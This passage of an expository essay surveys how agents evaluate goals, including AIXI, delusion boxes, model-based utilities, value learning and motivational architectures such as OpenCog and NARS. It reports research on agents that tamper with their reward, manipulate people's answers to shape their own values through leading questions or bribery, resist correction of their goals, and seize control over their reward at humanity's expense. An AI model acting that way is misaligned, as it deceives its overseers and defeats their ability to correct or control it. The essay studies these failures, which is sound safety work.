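Here *t* is a single step, *h* is the history that follows it, *r*(*t*) is the reward for the step, and *γ*(*t*) is a number from 0 to 1 that scales how much everything afterwards counts. Adding the same step before two futures can shrink the difference between them but can't reverse their ranking.

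Some ordinary goals break the fifth axiom. Suppose a chemist wants one of two vials heated and the other cooled, and doesn't care which. The agent should then give the second vial whichever treatment the first didn't get, but no reward based only on the current vial can express that preference. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) had already found tasks that no Markov reward can express, and gave efficient methods for checking whether a particular task is one of them. Here the chemist can easily fix the problem by including the first vial's treatment in what the agent observes with the second.

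Goals that limit an average cause a more serious problem, because they can violate the independence axiom. Suppose the chemist wants as many crystals as possible, provided that expected fumes stay at or below 1 unit. Method A yields 4 grams of crystals and 1 unit of fumes, while method B yields 10 grams and 2 units. She must prefer A, because B breaks the limit. Now let a coin toss decide whether the chosen method runs at all. Method A then averages 2 grams and half a unit, and method B averages 5 grams and 1 unit, which the limit allows. She now prefers B, although the axiom requires her preference to stay the same because the coin toss affects both methods in the same way.

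Bowling and colleagues conclude that goals of this kind do not always fit their definition of a goal. People often set limits on averages, and a limit on average fumes doesn't seem foolish, though a defender of the reward hypothesis could still call the chemist irrational. The theorem doesn't settle that dispute, but it identifies the assumptions a defender would have to justify.

### When a hypothesis stops predicting

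Wyeth and Hutter avoid the restriction to reward sums by letting AIXI maximise a utility function over whole histories. They require the function to be continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future make very little difference. Without this condition there may be no best policy. Their example is an agent that can claim a single prize, worth 1 − 1/*t* if it claims at step *t*. The prize is worth 0.9 at step 10 and 0.99 at step 100. Waiting one more step always increases the prize, so no claiming time is best, and an agent that never claims gets nothing.

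A utility function over whole histories also exposes a gap in AIXI's forecasts. Some programs output a few observations and then run forever without producing another. AIXI can't leave them out in advance, because no algorithm can identify all such programs. If the programs that predict crystals have a total weight of 0.5, those that predict ash have 0.3, and the remaining 0.2 belongs to programs that stop producing observations once the vial is heated, the forecasts add up to only 0.8.

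In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Martin, Everitt and Hutter interpret the missing 0.2 as the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die. They define death as receiving no more observations and taking no more actions. They prove that an agent using AIXI's usual sum of rewards behaves exactly as if it expected to enter a state that gives a reward of 0 forever.

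Wyeth and Hutter illustrate the effect with two actions. The safe one always pays 1. The risky one pays 2, but half the time the interaction ends before the payment arrives. The first reward counts for 1/2, the second for 1/4, the third for 1/8 and so on. Always choosing the safe action is worth

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \cdots = 1$$

For the risky action, the chance of still receiving payments also halves at each step, so always choosing it is worth

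$$2\left(\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 + \tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14 + \tfrac18\cdot\tfrac18 + \cdots\right) = 2 \cdot \tfrac13 = \tfrac23$$

The agent prefers safety. If the risky action never ended the interaction, it would be worth 2.

This preference depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. If we subtract 3 from both rewards, the safe action gives −2 and the risky one −1. Always choosing the safe action then has a value of −2 and always choosing the risky one −1/3, so the agent prefers the risky one. Adding a constant to every utility didn't affect the choice between heating and cooling a single vial, but it matters here because the constant applies only to steps the agent survives, while death stays at 0. Martin and colleagues prove the general result for an agent that knows its environment: if all rewards are negative and some action brings certain death, the agent will take such an action.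 They tentatively suggest using this as a safety device that would make an agent shut itself down once it became capable enough, but they acknowledge that a suicidal agent would be dangerous in other ways.

An AIXI agent also becomes overconfident about its survival. Suppose it gives equal weight to a hypothesis on which heating is harmless and one on which each heating has a 1/2 chance of destroying the computer. Surviving one heating makes the harmless hypothesis twice as likely as the other, and surviving ten makes it 1,024 times as likely. The agent never observes its own destruction, which would be the strongest evidence against the harmless hypothesis. Martin and colleagues prove that the agent's estimate of the risk on the path it follows tends to zero, whatever the true risk. It may still believe that an action it has never tried would kill it.

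Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability usually corresponds to a real chance of death. A silent program may be a bad predictor. They suggest treating the missing 0.2 as ignorance, so that the true chance of crystals could be anything from 0.5 to 0.7, with the rest going to other outcomes. To get a single number, they use the Choquet integral, a kind of average for probabilities that do not add up to 1. In their setting, this means the agent assigns each piece of missing probability to the least valuable continuation its utility function allows, then averages as usual.

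The standard value function, the expected total reward of following a policy, is a special case of this pessimistic average. If rewards can't be negative and 0 is a possible reward, the worst continuation gives a reward of 0 at every step, so it adds nothing to the total, and neither does death. An agent that expects to die therefore assigns each policy the same value as an agent that doesn't know what comes next and assumes the worst.

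They can disagree when 0 is not a possible reward. The safe and risky actions give rewards of only 1 or 2, so the worst continuation after a silence gives 1 at every step. Wyeth and Hutter note that this raises the value of the risky policy above 2/3. The fill-in rewards add another 2/3, bringing the total to 4/3, which is higher than the value of the safe policy. If the designer adds 0 to the list of possible rewards, the risky policy's value drops back to 2/3 and the safe policy has the higher value, even though neither action ever gives a reward of 0.

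This sensitivity is a reason for caution about both readings. Wyeth and Hutter accept that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism, and they mention rescaling the forecasts to add up to 1 as an alternative, which would give crystals 0.625 and ash 0.375. The death reading is also more flexible than the Choquet integral, because a designer can assign any utility to a history that ends early, including a utility higher than the worst continuation's.

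### Where the reward comes from

Hutter writes in his introduction to AIXI that designers usually don't know the environment or the utility function in advance. AIXI uses the mixture of programs to deal with the unknown environment. For the utility function, Hutter relies on someone else to send the reward. He expected that people would eventually be the environment the agent communicates with, and wrote that "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". AIXI can learn which outcomes people reward, but it cannot judge whether they are rewarding the right ones.

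Video games come with a score, and Leike describes agents that learn to play Atari games using the change in score as their reward. Most activities have no score, so someone has to define the reward. Bowling and colleagues provide a procedure for building a reward from preferences that satisfy their five axioms, but the designer must already have such preferences. They also consider a designer who observes more than the agent does. A chemist who can test the purity of crystals could reward purity even though the agent's camera shows only their colour.

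An agent with a built-in utility function doesn't need someone to keep sending it rewards, but a person still has to write the function. Wyeth and Hutter's continuity condition gives little guidance, since even Bostrom's sand-counting goal would satisfy it as long as later grains counted for less. An agent that depends on a reward signal has a further problem, because it may be able to raise the signal without making any crystals.

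## What the evaluation is applied to

Suppose a chemist types a number into the laboratory computer after each vial, 1 for crystals and 0 for anything else, and the computer maximises the total. The computer can get a 1 by making crystals or, if it can write to the file that stores the chemist's entries, by editing the file. Its utility function does not favour making crystals over editing the file. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend.

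The designer could instead have the computer score the camera image, or the contents of the vial as its world model represents them. The computer could also start without a settled utility function and work out from evidence what the chemist wants.

| What the agent evaluates | What it computes | What this favours | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward it receives | The expected total of future rewards | Anything that raises the signal | The agent may gain control of the signal |
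| Its observations | How likely, and how soon, it will observe the goal | Anything that produces the right image | A fake image scores as well as a real one |
| The state of the world in its model | The utility of each possible state, weighted by its probability | Changing the world and keeping the model accurate | The function may omit something important or stop fitting the model |
| A utility function it is uncertain about | The average score under several candidate functions, weighted by their probabilities | Results that probable candidates rate highly, and finding out which candidate is right | The agent may influence the evidence |

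### The delusion box

A robot rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles will soon learn to do both by turning in circles. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) uses this example to introduce a more general shortcut, the "delusion box", which is any mechanism that lets an agent alter its inputs before they reach it.

The box sits between the agent and the rest of the environment. When the hot plate, the vial and the camera produce an observation, the box runs a program on it and passes the result to the agent. At every step the agent chooses both an ordinary action and the box's program. At first the program leaves the observations unchanged. The agent doesn't know in advance that the box exists, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to become as confident of the box's existence as their arguments require.

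They consider four agents that choose actions much as AIXI does but have different utility functions. They offer arguments about these agents rather than full proofs.

The reinforcement-learning agent maximises reward, so it programs the box to output a constant reward of 1. Let *p* be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let *r* be the average reward it expects from honest work if it does. Using the box is worth at least *p*. Honest work is worth at most *pr* + (1 − *p*), which generously assumes that it would earn the full reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore switches to the box, at the latest, when

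$$p > \frac{1}{2-r}$$

The agent needs to be about 67% sure of the box if honest work earns 0.5 on average, and about 91% sure if honest work earns 0.9.

The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the value. Suppose a single image of crystals satisfies the goal and making crystals takes four steps. The box can supply the image in one step, so using it is worth at least *p*/2, while making the crystals is worth at most 1/16. The agent will therefore use the box if *p* is greater than 1/8.

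The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation. It can program the box to show the same blank image forever, after which all its predictions will be correct.

The knowledge-seeking agent gains utility by ruling out hypotheses about its environment. Ring and Orseau argue that the ideal version of this agent will not consistently use the box, because it learns nothing new about the vial from images it composed itself.

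Of the other three agents, the reinforcement-learning agent uses the box to replace only its reward and can still see the laboratory. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they can no longer see the laboratory.

Ring and Orseau give a reason to doubt that an agent that feeds itself the maximum reward is harmless. In their example, the environment can rewrite the agent's code, replacing it with a simple program that always sets the box to output 0. The agent then receives the maximum reward for exactly as long as its original code survives, so its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to survive. They suggest that a goal-seeking agent might similarly look for safety before using the box, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating. The survival result covers only a special case and an agent that already knows its environment,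 though they expect it to hold more widely.

The arguments also assume that the box gives the agent complete control of its inputs without effort. A real agent might find only a partial shortcut, or one that takes a lot of work. It would then use the shortcut in fewer cases, but it would still be maximising the same thing.

### Scoring the world instead of the signal

People can care about things they are not observing. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight as he writes. He believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges that they are reasonably happy. He bases that judgement on his mental model of the house. He wants to keep the dogs well, so he has a reason to avoid delusions about them.

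Hibbard proposes that an agent evaluate outcomes in the same way. It first infers a model of its environment from its history, then computes utility from the states of that model:

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

Here *h* is the history, *q* is the model that best explains it, and *z* is a possible sequence of hidden states in that model, such as what was in the vial at each step. The agent scores every such sequence and weights each score by the sequence's probability.

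Suppose the function gives 1 for crystals in the vial and 0 for anything else. The computer heats the vial, the camera shows crystals, and the model gives a probability of 0.95 that the vial contains crystals, so the history scores 0.95. Now suppose the computer instead leaves the vial alone and tapes a photograph of crystals over the lens. The image is the same, but the history includes the taping. If the model then gives a probability of 0.02 that the vial contains crystals, the history scores 0.02. A function that scored only the image would rate the two histories equally. This is why Hibbard insists that the function depend on the agent's actions as well as its observations.

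This agent may still experiment with a delusion box to learn how it works. It has no reason to keep using the box after that, and some reason to stop, because a covered camera makes its later decisions worse.

The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model of the environment. Hibbard says this is easy if the designer already knows the environment completely, as in chess, and impossible if the designer knows nothing about it. The physical world falls in between. There, the designer can supply specifications such as descriptions, images or tables of numbers, and the agent looks for matching structures in its model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. Hibbard also suggests a training period in which a separate utility function motivates the agent to learn its model, until the model's predictions are accurate enough to switch to the permanent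 function.

Hibbard supports his proposal with two worked examples rather than a general proof. The proposal also depends on the model being right. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a short account of the same idea, points out that a wrong model can be a more immediate problem than self-delusion, as when someone mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

Even with a perfect model, a system can choose badly if its utility function leaves out something important. In 2001 Hibbard suggested building a system that takes actions expected to lead to many positive human emotions, which a trained recogniser would identify from faces, voices and body language. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, objects that the system would score highest by making huge numbers of cheap animatronic figures that the recogniser classifies as happy. Hibbard has since acknowledged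 the flaw. Similarly, if the laboratory computer's function counts vials that contain crystals but ignores the size of the crystals, the best plan might be to put a speck of crystal in each of ten thousand tiny vials.

A designer could add a minimum size, but Soares argues that such patches only lead the system to the nearest remaining loophole. He describes a 2002 experiment in which a genetic algorithm, a program that evolves designs by trial and selection, had to produce an oscillating circuit. The algorithm found a solution nobody had thought to rule out, turning the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby machines.

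### When the model changes

Hibbard's agent keeps learning, so a better model may eventually replace the one its utility function was written for. The new model may not contain the things that the function scores. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this problem an ontological crisis. An ontology here is the set of states and objects that a model uses to describe the world.

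His example is an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it no longer has an obvious way to score outcomes.

Soares gives a similar example of a system whose goal is to make diamond. Its programmers define diamond as carbon atoms that each bond to four other carbon atoms, and they give the system a tool for finding atoms in its model. The system then develops a nuclear model that contains only protons, neutrons and electrons. If the tool finds no carbon in the new model, every plan gets the same score under that model. The system will then choose plans based only on theories that still treat carbon atoms as basic, even if it gives those theories a total probability of only 0.001 and the resulting plans are strange.

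AIXI avoids the problem because the format of its observations and rewards never changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people who build agents care about changes in the world. The reward is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may try to manipulate it.

De Blanc proposes translating the new model's states into the old model's states and then applying the old utility function. The translation can be uncertain, so a new state may correspond to one old state with probability 0.7 and to another with 0.3. A second map translates in the other direction. With a good pair of maps, translating a state from either model into the other, predicting an action's effect there and translating the result back should give roughly the same answer as predicting the effect directly. De Blanc's program searches for the maps that minimize the difference between the two predictions.

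He tested the method on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five positions. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the new right-hand end to the old one with near certainty, so the agent still wanted to stand there. The program split the new middle position almost equally between the two old middle positions. If the agent had given a utility of 10 to the third of the four old positions and 0 to the rest, the new middle position would have a utility of about 5 and the fourth of the five new positions would have 10.

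This answer is sensible, but the case is very easy because the two corridors have almost the same structure, while an atomic model and a quantum model do not. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says that it works only for models with a finite number of states and would take too much computation for large ones. Soares thinks a solution will probably need a better understanding of models with several levels of description, because people rarely think about diamonds or vials in terms of atoms.

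### Learning what to value

The designer may not be able to write the right utility function at all. In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed giving an agent a pool of possible utility functions and a rule for assigning each one a probability based on the agent's history, as LessWrong Wiki's *Value learning* describes. The agent rates each possible future by its average score under all the functions. *Value learners and wireheading*, a forum discussion of the proposal, stresses that the agent weights the functions by the probabilities they would have if that future came about. In symbols, the agent chooses

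$$\arg\max_{a}\sum_{w} P(w \mid e, a)\sum_{u} u(w)\, P(C(u) \mid w)$$

where *a* is an action, *e* is the evidence so far, *w* is a possible future, *u* is one of the candidate functions, and *C(u)* means that *u* is the correct one.

The evidence could be, for example, a set of outcomes that people have labelled as good or bad. Soares considers a system that learns from such examples, as an image classifier learns to recognise cats from labelled pictures. He warns that the system may learn the wrong distinction. In a well-known story, a classifier that seemed to detect tanks hidden in woods had actually learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because the photographs with tanks were taken on a cloudy day. A value learner would have to notice when its examples are ambiguous in this way and ask its operators what they meant. It would also have to choose its questions well. Soares imagines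 a system that spends its first week asking about wind patterns, so that its programmers lose interest before it asks whether brains are necessary.

A utility function that the designer has already written can also be evidence of what the designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the agent interpret a stated reward function in light of the situations the designer had in mind. If the chemist wrote the reward while thinking about glass vials, it gives little evidence about whether to heat a plastic one. The paper's agent plans cautiously under this kind of uncertainty, and the experiments suggest that this can reduce harmful side effects.

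*CoinRun* (2023) tested a simpler method in a video game where training left it unclear whether the goal was to collect a coin or to move right. The standard agent moved right and picked up the coin only by accident. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in view behind it. A second agent formed both possible reward functions, showed a person images illustrating the difference, and received one bit of feedback about which was correct. In a level where monsters kept the standard agent stuck on the left, the second agent went straight to the coin.

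### When the agent can influence the answer

That person's answer did not depend on what the agent wanted. A more capable agent might predict the answer or affect it, and its present preferences would then influence what it learns to prefer. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) gives the example of an agent that is unsure whether it should bake cakes or kill people. The same problem can arise in the laboratory.

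Suppose the computer thinks the chemist is equally likely to want crystals or powder. One candidate utility function counts vials of crystals, and the other counts vials of powder. The computer has enough material for one vial of crystals or three vials of powder, and it can ask the chemist which to make before starting.

If the computer doesn't ask, it will make powder, which has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it will make whatever the chemist names. It should score the outcome of each possible answer by the utility function it would then know to be correct. This gives an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it asks.

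A small design error reverses this choice. Suppose the computer scores both futures with its present, evenly divided values. One vial of crystals then scores 0.5 and three vials of powder score 1.5, so asking has an average score of 1 and the computer does not ask. Armstrong notes that this mistake is obvious in a toy example but easy to make without realising it.

Correcting the error isn't enough if the computer can predict the reply. Suppose it has worked out that the chemist would say "crystals", but its learning rule changes its values only when someone actually answers. Asking would commit it to making one vial of crystals, worth 1, whereas if it doesn't ask, its values stay evenly divided and it can make three vials of powder and score 1.5.

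| Expected reply | How the computer scores the futures | Asking | Not asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crystals or powder, equally likely | By its present values | 1 | 1.5 |
| Crystals or powder, equally likely | By the values it would have in each future | 2 | 1.5 |
| Certainly crystals | By the values it would have in each future | 1 | 1.5 |
| Certainly powder | By the values it would have in each future | 3 | 1.5 |

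In the last row, the computer would give up almost 1.5 units of utility to ask and be told "powder". If one colleague would say "crystals" and another "powder", it would ask the second. Armstrong lists other ways to bias an answer, including leading questions, ambiguous wording, asking when the person is tired, and bribery.

Armstrong's remedy is to apply an ordinary rule about evidence to values. Someone who knows that tomorrow's test will convince them of a hypothesis should believe it today. Likewise, under this remedy, no action can change the probability that the agent expects to assign to a utility function later. A computer that foresees the answer "crystals" would already be certain that the chemist wants crystals. It would make one vial whether or not it asked, so it would gain nothing by not asking.

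The rule needs strengthening because some answers mix facts with values. Suppose the computer can make three vials of the easier product or one vial of the harder one, but won't find out which is easier until just before it starts. If it doesn't ask the chemist, it will make three vials of the easier product, with an expected value of 1.5. If it knows the chemist would reply "whichever is harder", asking leads to one vial of the right product, worth 1. So it avoids asking, even though the reply favours neither crystals nor powder on average. Armstrong therefore requires the rule to hold given any fact, such as the fact that crystals are easier. He says he doesn't know how to build such an agent and that the condition may be too strong to be useful.

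He also describes a cruder design that makes the agent indifferent to changes in its values. When the agent switches utility functions, it receives a fixed adjustment that cancels the expected gain or loss. If it expected a score of 10 under the old function and expects 4 under the new one, the adjustment is +6. The agent then has no reason to resist the change or to encourage it. But it will also sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain under its present function, and it may not preserve the mechanism that updates its values. Soares describes a worse possibility for an agent without this adjustment, which might remove its own value-learning system if it rates animatronic figures highly and foresees that more training would lower that rating.

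*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) gives an example of a learning process that the agent can manipulate. An algorithm that gains when a user enters the correct password has a reason to tell the user the password while supposedly asking for it. An agent cannot manipulate the process if nothing it does can influence what it learns about its reward function. But people are easy to influence, so a process that relies on their answers will not easily meet this condition. In his 2015 book, Hibbard suggests evaluating outcomes at one time from the perspective of people at a different time, to stop an agent from gaining by changing what people want.

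### Testing where the reward comes from

Ring and Orseau assumed that their agents had already learned about the delusion box. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that a sufficiently advanced agent would try to find out whether it could control its reward. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* explains the argument with a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1 showing how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as reward.

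Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. Its reward may equal the number on the box, or it may equal the number the camera sees. The agent can test which is right by putting paper showing a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the paper, so the agent will discard the first hypothesis and start maximising the number the camera sees. More energy would always help it protect the camera from accidents and people, and Cohen and his colleagues conclude that the agent would leave none for human survival.

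In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview, Cohen sets out the assumptions behind this conclusion:

- The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it runs a test if the answer is worth the cost.
- It does not begin by treating the box hypothesis as far more likely than the camera hypothesis.
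- The test is cheap.
- The agent has enough possible actions that some plan for taking lasting control of the reward probably exists.
- A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a less capable one in any contest that it is possible to win.

The test itself follows from the first four, and the danger to people also requires the last two.

A simple calculation shows how the middle assumptions interact. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 a step, a failed test costs 0.1 in lost work, and covering the camera would earn 1 a step if the camera hypothesis is true. If the agent gives that hypothesis a probability of *p* and counts the next *N* rewards, testing is worthwhile when

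$$0.4\,pN > 0.1\,(1-p)$$

For an agent that counts only the next reward, the test is worth running if *p* is above 0.2. If the agent counts the next hundred rewards, *p* only has to be above about 0.0025. The test is not worth the effort if the camera hypothesis has a probability of one in a billion and only five rewards count.

Cohen accepts that the argument does not apply to some agents. For a chess program, "reward comes from winning" is a much simpler theory than one about a computer on planet Earth that scores its games, so the third assumption fails. A short-sighted agent has less reason to run tests, because they use up much of the period it plans for. Cohen has also designed an agent that does not satisfy the second assumption, but he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that do unless designers take special care.

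One of the podcast's hosts suggests showing the agent the piece of paper a few times during training and signalling that the resulting number doesn't count. Cohen replies that if the signal were sent with a button, the agent could adopt the theory that reward equals what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. Enough complications of this kind might make the camera theory too complex for the agent to take seriously, and he would like researchers to investigate that. The other host points out that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed. Cohen agrees that taking over the world is hard, but he thinks an agent that couldn't do it would avoid obvious tampering, because people would switch it off.

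A more basic objection comes from Alex Turner, an AI researcher who argues that trained agents do not aim for reward. He holds that reward determines which behaviours survive training, and that the agent need not represent or pursue it. One of the hosts compares this to breeding from the best-performing dog in each litter, where no dog learns that it is being selected. The standard agent in *CoinRun* fits Turner's view, since it headed for the right-hand wall after training. However, the researchers gave it no further reward information in the test, so it could not learn that it was mistaken.

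Cohen's reply concerns agents that have to discover their goals as they operate. An agent that faces one new video game after another can do well only if it treats some observation, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be doing, and it may be able to interfere with that observation. Cohen also doubts that any system could become far better than people at obtaining reward without trying to obtain it. His reply is strongest for agents that keep working out new goals and weaker for a system that learned a fixed set of habits in training. Experiments are needed to find out which kind of system training produces.

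## How designers of general intelligence build in a value system

Designers who don't want to leave an agent's goals to training can write a value system into its architecture. *A survey of motivation frameworks for intelligent systems* divides the work into encoding the system's needs, generating particular goals from them, and selecting which goals to act on. Most of the many proposed designs exist only on paper or as small prototypes. We can compare these designs by asking how the laboratory computer would decide whether to heat a fresh vial.

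### Novamente's pleasure node

In 2002 Ben Goertzel was building an AI system, Novamente, that he hoped would eventually improve its own code. He worried that a rule such as "be good to humans" would not survive as the system rewrote itself. Goertzel (2002) proposed a hierarchy of values with the most abstract at the top, because he guessed that abstract values were the most likely to last.

He divided the values he wanted into easy and hard ones. The easy values, which a program can measure mathematically, include creating new patterns, knowing a diverse set of patterns and preserving patterns that have proved useful. The hard values concern life and happiness, and a young AI has no concept of either.

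Novamente contained a PleasureNode, loosely equivalent to the signals that produce pleasure in a brain. The system's simplest goal was to increase the node's satisfaction. Goertzel wired the easy values directly into the node. For the hard ones, he planned to give teachers a control for raising the system's pleasure when it was around happy people, so that it would learn to value their happiness.

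If the laboratory computer worked this way, heating an unfamiliar compound would raise the node's satisfaction by revealing a new pattern. By the tenth vial the computer would find little new, and it would keep making crystals only if the chemist had rewarded it often enough for making them. Novelty and the chemist's approval both act on the same node, so when they conflict, the computer would choose the plan it expects to produce more satisfaction over time.

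While experimenting with prototypes, Goertzel's team found that they also had to give early systems the goal of keeping themselves healthy. This goal made the systems treat running out of memory as bad immediately, without working out whom it might eventually harm.

Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed the opposite arrangement, with friendliness to humans as the top goal and everything else serving it. He argued that such a system would modify itself only in ways that made it friendlier. Goertzel thought so specific a value would be unnatural for a nonhuman mind and would not last, though he admitted that both were relying on intuition. The obvious drawback of his own arrangement is that the values he expected to last do not refer to people. He noted that a system might become superhumanly intelligent at mathematics or weather analysis without learning to tell whether a person is happy.

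### Needs that compete

The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner's Psi theory replaces the single pleasure signal with several needs that the agent tries to keep satisfied. Joscha Bach turned the theory into an AI architecture, MicroPsi. Bach (2015), in *MicroPsi FutureAI Spring 2016*, describes bodily urges for food and intactness and cognitive urges for competence and for reducing uncertainty, all of which feed a mechanism that selects a motive. Finding things out is therefore a need in its own right, though hunger can take priority over it.

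In Psi theory, a motive is stronger when the need is more pressing and when the agent is more likely to satisfy it. Suppose the laboratory computer runs on a battery. Its urge to learn what is in the vial is 0.8, and heating the vial has a 0.6 chance of revealing this, so the motive's strength is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Its urge to recharge is 0.6, with a 0.9 chance of success, which gives 0.54, so it recharges first. The theory also includes a selection threshold that favours the current motive. If the computer had already started the experiment, a threshold of 0.1 would raise that motive to 0.58, and it would continue. Without a threshold, an agent with two similar needs could keep switching between them and satisfy neither.

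Psi agents also have modulators, settings such as arousal that change how the agent thinks without changing what it needs. A highly aroused agent acts sooner and considers less. The Psi design resembles Heylighen's account of organisms, in which whichever mechanism suits the situation can take over. Bach ran MicroPsi agents in simulated worlds, and programmers used a related system, OpenPsi, to control characters in a game.

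### OpenCog's motivational system

OpenPsi belongs to OpenCog, the open-source project that grew out of Novamente. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) describes CogPrime, a design from 2012 that remained the project's default. CogPrime creates, merges and deletes subgoals that serve its top-level goals, then chooses actions likely to achieve them in the current context. According to *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), the system learns rules of the form "Context & Procedure → Goal". The laboratory computer might learn that if the vial comes from Tuesday's batch (the context), heating it (the procedure) produces crystals (the goal).

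Mikeda and Goertzel (2026), in *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, adapt OpenPsi to agents that mostly talk. Their agents regulate needs such as competence, uncertainty reduction, affiliation with the user and legitimacy, which means staying within ethical and safety limits. The aim is to keep each need within an acceptable band, so that an agent doesn't try to nurture its user without limit. For careful decisions, the agent scores each action:

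$$\text{Score}(a)=\sum_i w_i\Big(\prod_j C_{ij}(a)\Big)^{1/p_i}\prod_k\big(1-D_{ik}(a)\big)$$

Here *w* is the weight of goal *i*, each *C* is a consideration in favour of the action under that goal, *p* is the number of these considerations, and each *D* is a consideration against it. The power 1/*p* makes the middle term a geometric mean. An action that scores 0.9 on one consideration and 0.1 on another gets 0.3, where an ordinary average would give 0.5, so a high score on one consideration does less to offset a low score on another.

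Mikeda and Goertzel want strong objections, especially about safety, to work almost as vetoes. The formula doesn't guarantee this, because each objection lowers the score only for its own goal. Suppose competence and legitimacy each have a weight of 0.5 and heating the vial scores 0.8 on both, but the risk of smoke raises an objection of 1 under legitimacy. The objection cancels the legitimacy score, but heating still totals 0.5 × 0.8 + 0 = 0.4. If leaving the vial alone scores 0.3 on both goals, its total is 0.3, so the computer heats the vial. The designers would have to enter the smoke objection under every goal to make it a real veto.

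The agent blends this careful score with a faster judgement that responds to its most pressing need:

$$\pi(a)=\lambda\,\pi_{\text{fast}}(a)+(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{slow}}(a)$$

The weight *λ* rises with urgency and arousal and falls when the situation calls for careful thought. Suppose smoke appears. The fast judgement gives 0.9 to switching off the hot plate and 0.1 to scanning the vial, while the slow one gives 0.2 and 0.8. If *λ* is 0.9, switching off scores 0.83, so the computer switches off the hot plate. If *λ* is 0.2, switching off scores only 0.34, so the computer scans the vial.

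The same machinery can lead an agent to ask for clarification. In one of Mikeda and Goertzel's examples, a user asks a research assistant to summarise the literature on memory consolidation during sleep. The request is so broad that the agent's need to reduce uncertainty rises sharply, and it asks the user to narrow the topic before it searches. Mikeda and Goertzel present their work as a partly formalised synthesis, not a complete implemented system. According to *About MeTTaMo (Motivational framework)*, code is public for MetaMo, the framework meant to keep an agent's motivations from changing too abruptly.

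In 2002, Goertzel asked whether values survive self-modification. The question was still open when he returned to it at the AGI-26 conference. In *Goals That Grow Back*, he imagines deleting the sentence that states an agent's goal. Most current AI systems would then stop pursuing the goal. An agent "possesses" a goal, in his sense, if its memories and habits would rebuild the goal and restore its control over behaviour. He proposes damaging copies of an agent by different amounts and measuring how long the goal takes to return.

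He believes his OmegaClaw agents, some of which he was running from a laptop, can have goals in this way. He had worked out the theory but had not yet done the experiments. If he is right, a drawback is that a goal that grows back after an accident might also grow back after the agent's owner tries to correct it.

### Goals with degrees of desire

Pei Wang has been developing the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) since the 1990s for machines that never have enough knowledge or time. In his course notes, *Artificial General Intelligence*, he criticizes AI researchers for usually describing a goal as certain, static and complete. A NARS goal is an event the system desires to bring about, and new evidence can change how strongly the system desires it.

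Xu (2026), in *Anti-Goal Reasoning*, explains the definition. The desire-value of an event is the truth-value of the statement "this event leads to the desired state", where "the desired state" stands for all the system's current goals together. A truth-value consists of two numbers:

$$f=\frac{w^+}{w},\qquad c=\frac{w}{w+k}$$

The frequency *f* is the share of the evidence that supports the statement. The confidence *c* grows with the total amount of evidence *w*, and *k* is a constant, usually 1.

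Suppose heating has produced crystals in 7 of 10 trials, which gives a frequency of 0.7 and a confidence of 10/11, or about 0.91. Suppose also that the computer desires crystals with a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9. To reason backwards from crystals to heating, it multiplies the two frequencies, which gives the desire to heat a frequency of 0.7. It then multiplies that by both confidences, which gives the desire a confidence of about 0.57. The desire to heat is therefore weaker and less certain than the desire for crystals.

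DriftNARS, a recent version of NARS described in *DriftScript* (2026), combines the two numbers into an expectation and uses it to make decisions. The usual formula is *c* × (*f* − 0.5) + 0.5, which gives 0.61 here. A value of 0.5 is neutral, so the evidence favours heating.

Now suppose the chemist also wants, just as strongly, for the computer to avoid smoke, and that heating produced smoke on 8 of 10 other occasions. The smoke goal alone gives heating a desire frequency of only 0.2, with a confidence of about 0.65. NARS pools the evidence behind the two desire-values to get a frequency of about 0.41, a confidence of 0.76 and an expectation of 0.43, so the computer does not heat the vial. Wang explains in *A General Theory of Intelligence* that the system makes this adjustment before it commits to a goal, because otherwise it might act on one goal and detect only afterwards that it had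 ruined a more important one.

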